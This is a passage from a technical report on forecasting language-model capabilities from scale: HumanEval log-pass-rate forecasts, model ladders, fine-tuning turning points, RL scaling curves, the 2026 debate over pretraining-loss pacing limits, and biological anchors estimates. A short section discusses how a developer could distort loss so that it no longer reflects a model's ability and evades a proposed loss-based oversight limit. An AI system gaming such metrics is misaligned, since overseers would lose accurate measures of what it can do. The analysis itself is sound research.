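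OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, rather than the rates themselves. If a model solves half the problems every time and the other half 1% of the time, its ordinary average is 50.5%, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10%. Progress on hard problems can therefore raise this measure substantially while barely changing the ordinary average. The measure is undefined if a model never solves one of the problems, because zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI forecast this measure, not GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67%.

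OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training finished and used only information it had before training began, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the result. But it fitted the curves to smaller models' scores on the same problems, so the forecasts were extrapolations.

Extending the trend would have failed on another task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that good bets win and bad bets lose in all the worked examples in the prompt, but in the question itself, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. For example, someone might pay $10 for a 5% chance of winning $50, and win. The average payout is only $2.50, so taking the bet was a mistake. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, perhaps because they were quicker to pick up the misleading pattern, but GPT-4 reversed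 the trend.

### Tasks that small models almost always fail

OpenAI did not publish its full method, so Hu, Liu and colleagues developed an open one in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). They sample answers from a small model until one or two are correct, stopping after 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on the 4,000th attempt, they estimate a success rate of 1 in 4,000. Some small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

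Hu and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. In their formula, minus the logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of N, as in the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain jumps in performance on addition. Hu and colleagues fitted theirs to the average score and, separately, to each question. They trained one series of models on code alone and another on code mixed with general text.

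| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the best of these results. The same method had an error of 19% on Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a string of emojis. The forecast also extrapolated only a short distance. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and, because the amount of training text grew with model size, about 2.6 times the compute.

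Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models got nothing right in 100,000 attempts, so the curve had gaps. Hu and colleagues could fit curves to the first five tasks afterwards but did not claim to predict them.

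They proved that needing several steps would not explain the acceleration, because the hardest steps eventually slow progress down. They suggest instead that a network may contain more than one method for the same task. In an invented example, a rough method works better in small models, but a better method improves faster with size:

| Parameters | Success with the rough method | Success with the better method |
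|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.09% | almost zero |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 1.2% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 3% | 53% |

Someone who tested models of up to a billion parameters would mostly see the rough method at work. They might forecast that the largest model would get 3% of the answers right, but it would get more than half right. Hu and colleagues call their test of this idea superficial. They showed that a curve based on two methods fits the scores, but they did not look for the methods inside the networks.

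Repeated sampling doesn't work on multiple-choice exams, because random guessing produces far more correct answers than a small model's slight ability does. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead found a signal in how small models perform after fine-tuning on examples of the task. A model that only guesses when prompted may then do better than guessing. The more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be and still improve.

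Snell and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data. They used pretraining loss in place of size. For each amount of data, they estimated the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and then fitted a curve to these turning points:

E(D) = k(log D)^a + c

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at the turning point, and k, a and c are constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. The researchers checked this forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

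On four benchmarks, the forecasts came within 0.1 of the true turning point, measured in loss. They were this accurate up to 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K (school maths problems), but only 2.3 times on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure slightly overstates how far ahead the forecasts worked, because it counts the earliest successful forecast even though a later one, based on more compute, narrowly failed.

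Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. The three Llama 2 models they tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, all scored close to zero on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. After fine-tuning all three, they estimated that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They forecast only the size at which scores start to rise, not the size at which they reach, say, 90%.

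An error of 0.1 in the forecast loss can mean a large error in the number of parameters. In the APPS forecast, the turning point was only 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, yet reaching it would take a model more than four times as large.

Nobody has fully explained why fine-tuning shifts the turning point. It might speed up a change that would otherwise need a larger model, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

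### Multiple-choice exams

A series of small models, called a ladder, can forecast some exam scores across much larger gaps in compute. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, varying both model size and the amount of training text. Training all 16 took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder.

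To forecast a model's accuracy, the researchers first predict its loss on the correct answers, using a formula with the same form as Hoffmann's. They then convert that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to about 1,400 points from fully and partly trained ladder models. Each exam requires its own pair of curves.

The forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four of the eight exams, including MMLU. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, where they were off by about 17% of the actual score. When the researchers predicted accuracy from size and data in one step, the average error was over 30 points.

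Forecasters can partly tell in advance which predictions to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues compared the last ten saved copies of their largest ladder model and found that exams whose results varied more between copies tended to have larger forecasting errors. They had already left out two exams because the results were too noisy, so the average error of 4 points probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Errors were also larger when they used the same ladder to forecast a model with 32 billion parameters.

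Bhagia and colleagues had the model score each MMLU option separately as a continuation of the question, and took the most probable one as its answer. In the more familiar format, the model is given all the options and answers with a letter. Models below several billion parameters can't do this reliably, even when they do better than chance in the first format. The ladder could therefore forecast MMLU well in the first format but got hardly any signal from the second.

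Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and each of three wrong options 5%, with the rest going to other text. It gets the question right because the correct option is the most probable of the four. A larger model gives the correct option 30% but one of the wrong options 40%, so it gets the question wrong. A forecast based only on the probability of the correct option, which has tripled, would miss this failure.

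Including the wrong options doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because their probabilities also have to be forecast. When Bhagia and colleagues switched to a loss that took wrong answers into account, their prediction error on MMLU for the smaller target model rose from 1.3% to 18.3% of the actual score. The new loss reduced the error on some other exams.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that an average score can also hide progress when models improve on some questions and get worse on others. They tested 56 models and sorted exam questions by how well the weaker models did on them. As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell before rising, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat until performance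 on both kinds of question improved together.

One of the hard MMLU questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Weaker models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". They gave only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". As models grow, they may learn the physics before they learn to handle the negation, and so get worse at the question before they get better. Something similar may have happened on Hindsight Neglect.

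Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method. They fit separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, average the two, and convert the result into accuracy. On MMLU, the method captured a coming rise that an ordinary S-shaped curve missed. But they chose the curves' shapes to suit patterns they had already observed, and they used the larger models' scores to decide where the rise began. A forecaster with only the weaker models would not know that a rise was close.

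### Borrowing evidence from other models

Few researchers can afford to train a ladder, but the rest can use models that others have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combined score, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

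Within each family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families got more ability from the same compute than others. To forecast a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that links scores on that task to the combined scores, which lets them pool models with very different training. They report that models weaker than Llama 2 7B were enough to accurately predict several supposedly emergent abilities, and that models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents. They also registered their fitted curves to check them against future models.

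The method gives less information about the model size a task requires. Researchers must first estimate how efficiently a new model family turns compute into ability, usually by training and testing some of its smaller models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that post-training can bring out hidden abilities, so that models with similar training compute end up with very different scores.

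*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network. The network learns from the training histories of public models how accuracy tends to change, then predicts a new model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. It also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. It is probably the most flexible of these methods, but it doesn't explain why one task improves while another stalls.

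Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of several models will be better at a task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* addresses this easier problem by running each model once over records of experts doing a task. Measures from that run can rank models on tasks that weren't used to develop the method. A correct ranking would not show whether any model can do the task well enough to be useful.

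### How often the curves hold

Studies that report accurate forecasts can make forecasting look more reliable than it is, because tasks with irregular curves are easy to leave out. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and classified how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow the simple law that researchers usually fit. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

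Small changes in an experiment could also change the shape of the curve. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in a study by Magnusson and colleagues. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. Magnusson's study showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because its models were too similar in loss. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better for a reading test.

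The 39% figure is how often one type of curve fitted the data from one study, not the success rate of forecasts in general, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome some of the problems. Their results are compatible with the ladder's success, because Bhagia and colleagues kept the architecture and data mixture the same from the small models to the targets, fitted each exam separately and left out the noisiest ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that task forecasts compound the difficulties of loss forecasts, because each training stage and each evaluation brings more settings to get right.

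*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the pretraining budget, without using the loss, and finds predictable trends on several popular benchmarks. By contrast, Bhagia and colleagues got errors of over 30 points when they predicted accuracy in a single step, so the choice of formula and models probably matters a great deal. The paper also extends its law to different amounts of text per parameter and to coding tests that allow several attempts.

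*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds prompt length to the formula and reports accurate predictions for versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The same model can do better or worse depending on how much information is in the prompt, so a forecast that uses only training compute would miss part of the variation.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

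Curves for pretraining do not show how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's pass rate:

R = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, S is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from S to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. They usually fitted the curve without data from about the first 1,500 hours of processor time, because this made the fits more stable.

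*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that only a very long run can reliably identify the ceiling. The table compares two invented curves that both start at 20% and have B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 100,000 hours, while the other has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its halfway point after 200,000 hours.

| Hours of processor time | Pass rate with a ceiling of 60% | Pass rate with a ceiling of 100% |
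|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 20,000 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 900,000 | 56% | 85% |

Ordinary measurement noise would make these curves indistinguishable after 20,000 hours, although they lead to very different models. Some researchers therefore don't try to estimate the ceiling and instead fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. This line is meant to apply only before progress levels off.

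*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both approaches. Within the range used for fitting, each explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Beyond it, forecasts for maths were highly reliable up to twice the compute, but forecasts for coding and planning varied more because training was noisy.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* is about language models, but *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) ran a longer test in a computer game called Craftax. Its forecasts were accurate at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting. However, the best use of compute did not follow a single law throughout training, and the paper argues against expecting such laws in every environment. One difficulty is that a learner's behaviour affects which experiences it learns from next, whereas the text used in pretraining stays the same.

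### When every model scores zero

OpenAI could forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute because its small models sometimes solved the problems. Snell and colleagues started with models that did no better than chance, and they could forecast across about a fourfold increase at most. Even that required fine-tuning to raise some of the scores, because otherwise they would have had no turning points to fit. Ruan and colleagues can measure a model's general ability without testing it on the new task, but they need some informative scores on that task to link it to general ability.

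A long run of failures is very little help in predicting how large a model must be to start succeeding. Suppose a model with a billion parameters fails a task in all of 100,000 attempts. Its success rate is then probably below 0.003%. If the task follows the formula of Hu and colleagues with an exponent of 0.78, the value estimated earlier for three-digit addition, a model would have to be at least 32 times as large to reach 50%. With an exponent of 0.3, it would have to be at least 8,400 times as large. The failures do not determine which exponent is right, and the true success rate could be much lower than 0.003%, so they put no upper limit on the size required.

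The loss on a correct answer can sometimes help a forecaster, since a model gives that answer some probability even if it never produces it. Hu and colleagues used this loss for questions that were too hard for their small models. But they worked out how loss related to success from easier questions that those models sometimes got right. If no model has succeeded on any question of that kind, a forecaster can see the loss falling but can't tell how low it must get before a model succeeds.

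## Whether pretraining loss tells which tasks a model can do

Developers can forecast a model's loss before training it, so it would be useful to know which abilities come with which loss. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, challenged anyone who forecasts progress from loss curves to name the loss at which a model could do some specific dangerous thing. He thought GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text long used to test language models.

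Gradualists, who expect AI to improve without great leaps, reply that ordinary progress would have produced a score like GPT-3's within another year or two, so its abilities came early but weren't a break from earlier progress. Over a short range, task scores also tend to change roughly in proportion to loss, so a forecaster can extend a trend that has already begun. But both points concern abilities that some model has already shown, while Gwern was asking about one that no model has shown.

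### Different sizes at the same loss

Du and colleagues tested whether ability depends on loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same collection of text, with the same tokenizer and architecture, and tested copies saved throughout training. At equal loss, models of different sizes got about the same scores, though the smaller ones needed more text to reach that loss.

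On some tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On others, including MMLU and the GSM8K maths problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

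*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found something similar in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Loss strongly predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, whatever the model's size. Some changes happened only in the larger models, though. Every model learned early in training to give more probability to grammatical sentences with made-up content, but only the larger ones eventually learned to make those sentences less probable.

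These results make sense if models trained on the same text learn things in a similar order. Loss then indicates how far along a model is. A larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, but it has learned roughly what a smaller model has learned at the same loss. Training on different text could change the order, so the same loss might correspond to different abilities.

Once a task's loss threshold is known, the loss formula can turn it into a size. Suppose a task needs a loss of 2.10 on the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used. With their original constants, the smallest model that reaches it depends on how much text it trains on:

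| Training tokens | Parameters needed for a loss of 2.10 |
|---|---|
| 50 billion | No size is enough |
| 300 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 1.4 trillion | 2.9 billion |
| 15 trillion | 1.3 billion |

One loss threshold covers every row, so it is more general than a threshold in parameters. But Du and colleagues had no theory that predicted this threshold. They found their figure of 2.2 by training models past that point and looking at where the scores began to rise, and the figure applies only to their text and tokenizer.

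### The abilities along OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5. It did so when Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on development limits based partly on pretraining loss. He also described what OpenAI's models could do at different points on the loss curve.

In the table, the middle column gives the probability per correct token that would produce each loss.

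| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain of thought (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities that he cannot name |

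A fluent chatbot and a model that answers open questions in mathematics differ by only ten percentage points. No one could have predicted from the numbers alone that a model would be able to answer such questions at 47%.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* suggests that the models' mathematical ability improved fairly abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the important results started after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. No result could show that he was wrong, because he says that he does not know what the abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

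Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted where each ability would fall on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki had conceded much the same about OpenAI's own expectations. The nearest thing to a counterexample is probably Snell and colleagues' forecast for the APPS programming problems, but they worked with a different family of models and could not check the forecast.

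Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Yudkowsky's comment in his newsletter thezvi, accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows cause and effect. Almost everything about OpenAI's models was improving over the same period, so a newer model would tend to have both lower loss and better results even if neither caused the other. Testing whether loss itself matters requires comparing models that have the same loss but differ in other ways.

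### Nearly equal loss and very different ability

Twelve days later, Anthropic published a comparison of that kind in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which shows the company's own loss curve and discusses what loss leaves out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

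He objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created the index because models soon reach the top of any single benchmark. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index is based on item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

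In its simplest form, the method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and expects the model to score

1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting C, D and s to all the known results lets us compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. If one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and another scores 30% on a hard one, other models' results on both benchmarks show how much harder the second one is.

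As with IQ, the points on this scale depend on the assumptions behind it, so a ten-point gap may not mean the same thing throughout. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about a year and a half of progress, yet the two models differ in loss by only 0.002.

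Epoch scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. Anthropic's scores may not match these exactly because it mixes internal and public benchmarks, but a two-point difference for o3 does not affect the argument.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking models by loss would put these two in the wrong order. However, GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and neither of those models had the extensive training in reasoning that o1 and o3 received. Lower loss therefore seems to go with greater ability when post-training is more alike, though two models are very little evidence.

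OpenAI measured loss on pretrained models, before reinforcement learning. If it built o1 from the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, or a very similar one, their losses would be almost equal however much the later training improved o1. In the list of drawbacks quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.

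Pachocki could still defend loss as a measure of what a model can do in principle. On his view, pretraining creates latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring them out. The knowledge and partial skills behind o3's results would already have been present in a model like GPT-4o.

This may be largely right, but it makes loss less useful for forecasting. If any ability that later training produces counts as latent, then we learn what was latent only after that training. Two developers could start from the same pretrained model, and one might get it to solve a task years before the other. Pachocki also admits that progress in algorithms can make the stages of training harder to distinguish.

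Loss may be a better guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally. For example, a model might become able to do a calculation in its layers that it previously had to write down, but its loss would not show which calculation.

### Why the curve steepened in 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined how OpenAI's pretraining losses changed over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to data from 13 models, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also put on its chart.

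Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate. If the later rate continued, a company at 0.76 would take about five months to reach the range where Pachocki expects further abilities. Both rates are estimated from few data points, since there are only 13 models in total, and the later rate covers less than a year.

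OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI systems helping with the work. Mowshowitz points out how flat the curve was beforehand. GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

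The exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 later had a similar loss, so OpenAI could train a model with a much lower loss well before its main line of models reached that level. The earlier slope partly reflects which models the company chose to build and sell, so the break in 2026 need not mean that its researchers suddenly became seven times as productive.

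A chart of losses by release date can't separate these explanations. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the recent models fell on the old trend, the steepening would come from more compute, whereas losses below the trend would mean OpenAI had found better data or methods.

Better data is a serious possibility. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, about 10^19 operations, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

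They compared these models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not use loss on a fixed set of text, because the models had trained on different data, and a model tends to do well on text that resembles its training data. OpenAI's chart has the same weakness if the company changed its training data between models, as it very likely did over four years.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small.

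### One company's code

The held-out text comes from OpenAI's codebase. Testing every model on the same files removes some noise, since an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. But a small collection may contain only a few kinds of programs, and loss on these files is weak evidence of how well a model predicts a medical textbook or a conversation in Persian. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on many kinds of text, because good prediction on one kind may not carry over to the others.

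A change in the training mixture could therefore move the curve by itself. If OpenAI doubled the share of code in its training text, loss on its codebase would probably fall and the model would probably get better at programming, while its performance in history or law might stay the same or get worse. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mixture as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

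Loss is also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, because it is an average per token and tokenizers divide text differently. For example, two models might predict a program equally well, each with a total loss of 910 (the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the token probabilities). If one tokenizer splits the program into 1,000 tokens and the other into 950, the first model's loss per token is 0.91 and the second's is 0.96.

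OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it does not, and if the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens on this code, the chart understates the improvement after GPT-4. There would then have been more improvement in the flat years than the chart shows, and the steepening in 2026 would be less sharp.

Microsoft avoided the problem when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's files. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so Microsoft's result of 0.819 can be compared directly with OpenAI's results. It is close to the result for the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte. This measure divides the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

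Even with a perfect correction, a forecaster would struggle to tell how much a given fall in loss matters. Pachocki says nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this code. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss if that floor is 0.5, but 71% if it is 0.7. He expects small reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, but a forecaster who doesn't know the floor can't tell how close they are.

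### Better prediction with worse answers

A developer can also deliberately make loss a poor guide to a model's ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice this, but subtler versions might go unnoticed. Training a model for something other than next-token prediction could have a similar effect, even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

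Conversely, low perplexity does not guarantee correct predictions. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose warning appears in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, published a proof of this in January 2026 for a broad class of transformers. If such a model predicts some sequence correctly and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong even though the sequence has very low perplexity for the model.

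The proof relies on the fact that changing one token in a very long input barely changes what these networks compute at the end. Suppose a model has to copy a string of 1,000 tokens, all ones except for a single zero. The model may write a one where the zero belongs. If it gives each correct one a probability of 99.9% and the zero only 1%, its average loss is about 0.006, which is very low even though the copy is wrong.

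The researchers also showed that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. In an invented test of yes-or-no questions, for example, one model gets 90% of the answers right and is 99% sure of every answer, including the wrong ones. The other gets 80% right, with a confidence of 80% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model makes twice as many mistakes but has a lower loss (0.36, against 0.47 for the first), because loss penalises confident errors very heavily.

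These possibilities don't overturn the experiments in which loss and scores changed together. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still matches people's impressions of a model's performance in practice. But the proof shows that a low loss isn't sufficient evidence that a model can do a particular task, especially one in which a single wrong token spoils the result.

### From a loss to a named task

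A developer who keeps the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed can test saved copies of one model, note the loss at which it starts to do a task, and work out which other combinations of model size and amount of text should reach that loss and so start to do the task too. They still need to allow for chance, since the copies of Qwen2.5 that Zhao and colleagues trained could differ on exam answers despite similar training losses.

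If no model has done a task, researchers can't observe the loss it requires. They would have to estimate it from something else, such as knowledge of the steps in the task and how much each one contributes to predicting the text.

Post-training can also change which tasks a model can do without any change in pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, models have already reached the pretraining loss that this ability requires, and the loss curve would not help predict when the ability will appear.

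## Estimates of the size needed for human-level work

AI research is only a small part of the work that people do. Since 2020, several forecasters have estimated how much compute it would take to train a model to do human work more broadly, which no model could yet do. They based their estimates on the human brain, the formula for loss, or benchmark scores.

### From the brain to a training run

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main method, known as biological anchors, was to guess from the brain how large a network has to be and then calculate the compute needed to train it. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) summarizes the steps.

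The method begins with the number of operations the brain performs each second. The brain has roughly 200 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each one performs one operation a second (an illustration, not Cotra's own figure), the total is 2 × 10^14 operations a second. Cotra's method then multiplies the total by ten because artificial networks may be less efficient, giving 2 × 10^15.

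Cotra converted operations into parameters using the ratio between the two in existing networks. GPT-3 performs about two operations per parameter for each token, and a person takes about a quarter of a second to process a token. A network reading at human speed would therefore perform about eight operations per parameter per second. Dividing 2 × 10^15 operations per second by eight gives 250 trillion parameters, about 1,400 times the size of GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, this is near the middle of her estimates, whose 80% range ran from 300 billion to 10^18 parameters.

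A larger network also needs more data. Under the scaling law that Finnveden took from Kaplan and colleagues, the number of training tokens, D, should grow as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so a network with 250 trillion parameters would need about 65 trillion. Training it would take about 10^29 operations by the usual formula, 6 × N × D, or 300,000 times as many as GPT-3 took.

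That figure assumes that the network gets useful feedback on every token, as it does when predicting text. In many jobs, feedback comes much more slowly. Someone who plans a project may wait days to find out whether the plan was good. Cotra's effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse at the task. If the horizon is a day, each data point contains about 350,000 tokens' worth of experience instead of one, and the compute rises in proportion.

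The table gives the number of training operations for different sizes and horizons, including both ends of Cotra's range for size.

| Parameters | One token | One minute | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^29 | 10^32 |
| 250 trillion | 10^29 | 2 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^34 | 10^37 |
| 10^18 | 2 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^43 |

Lengthening the horizon from a token to a year multiplies the training compute by about 100 million. Going from the bottom to the top of the size range multiplies it by about 200 billion, because a larger network uses more compute per data point and also needs more data points. The compute estimate therefore depends most on the size estimate, which in turn depends on how many operations a synapse is equivalent to and how efficiently a network uses its parameters. Neither of these is well known.

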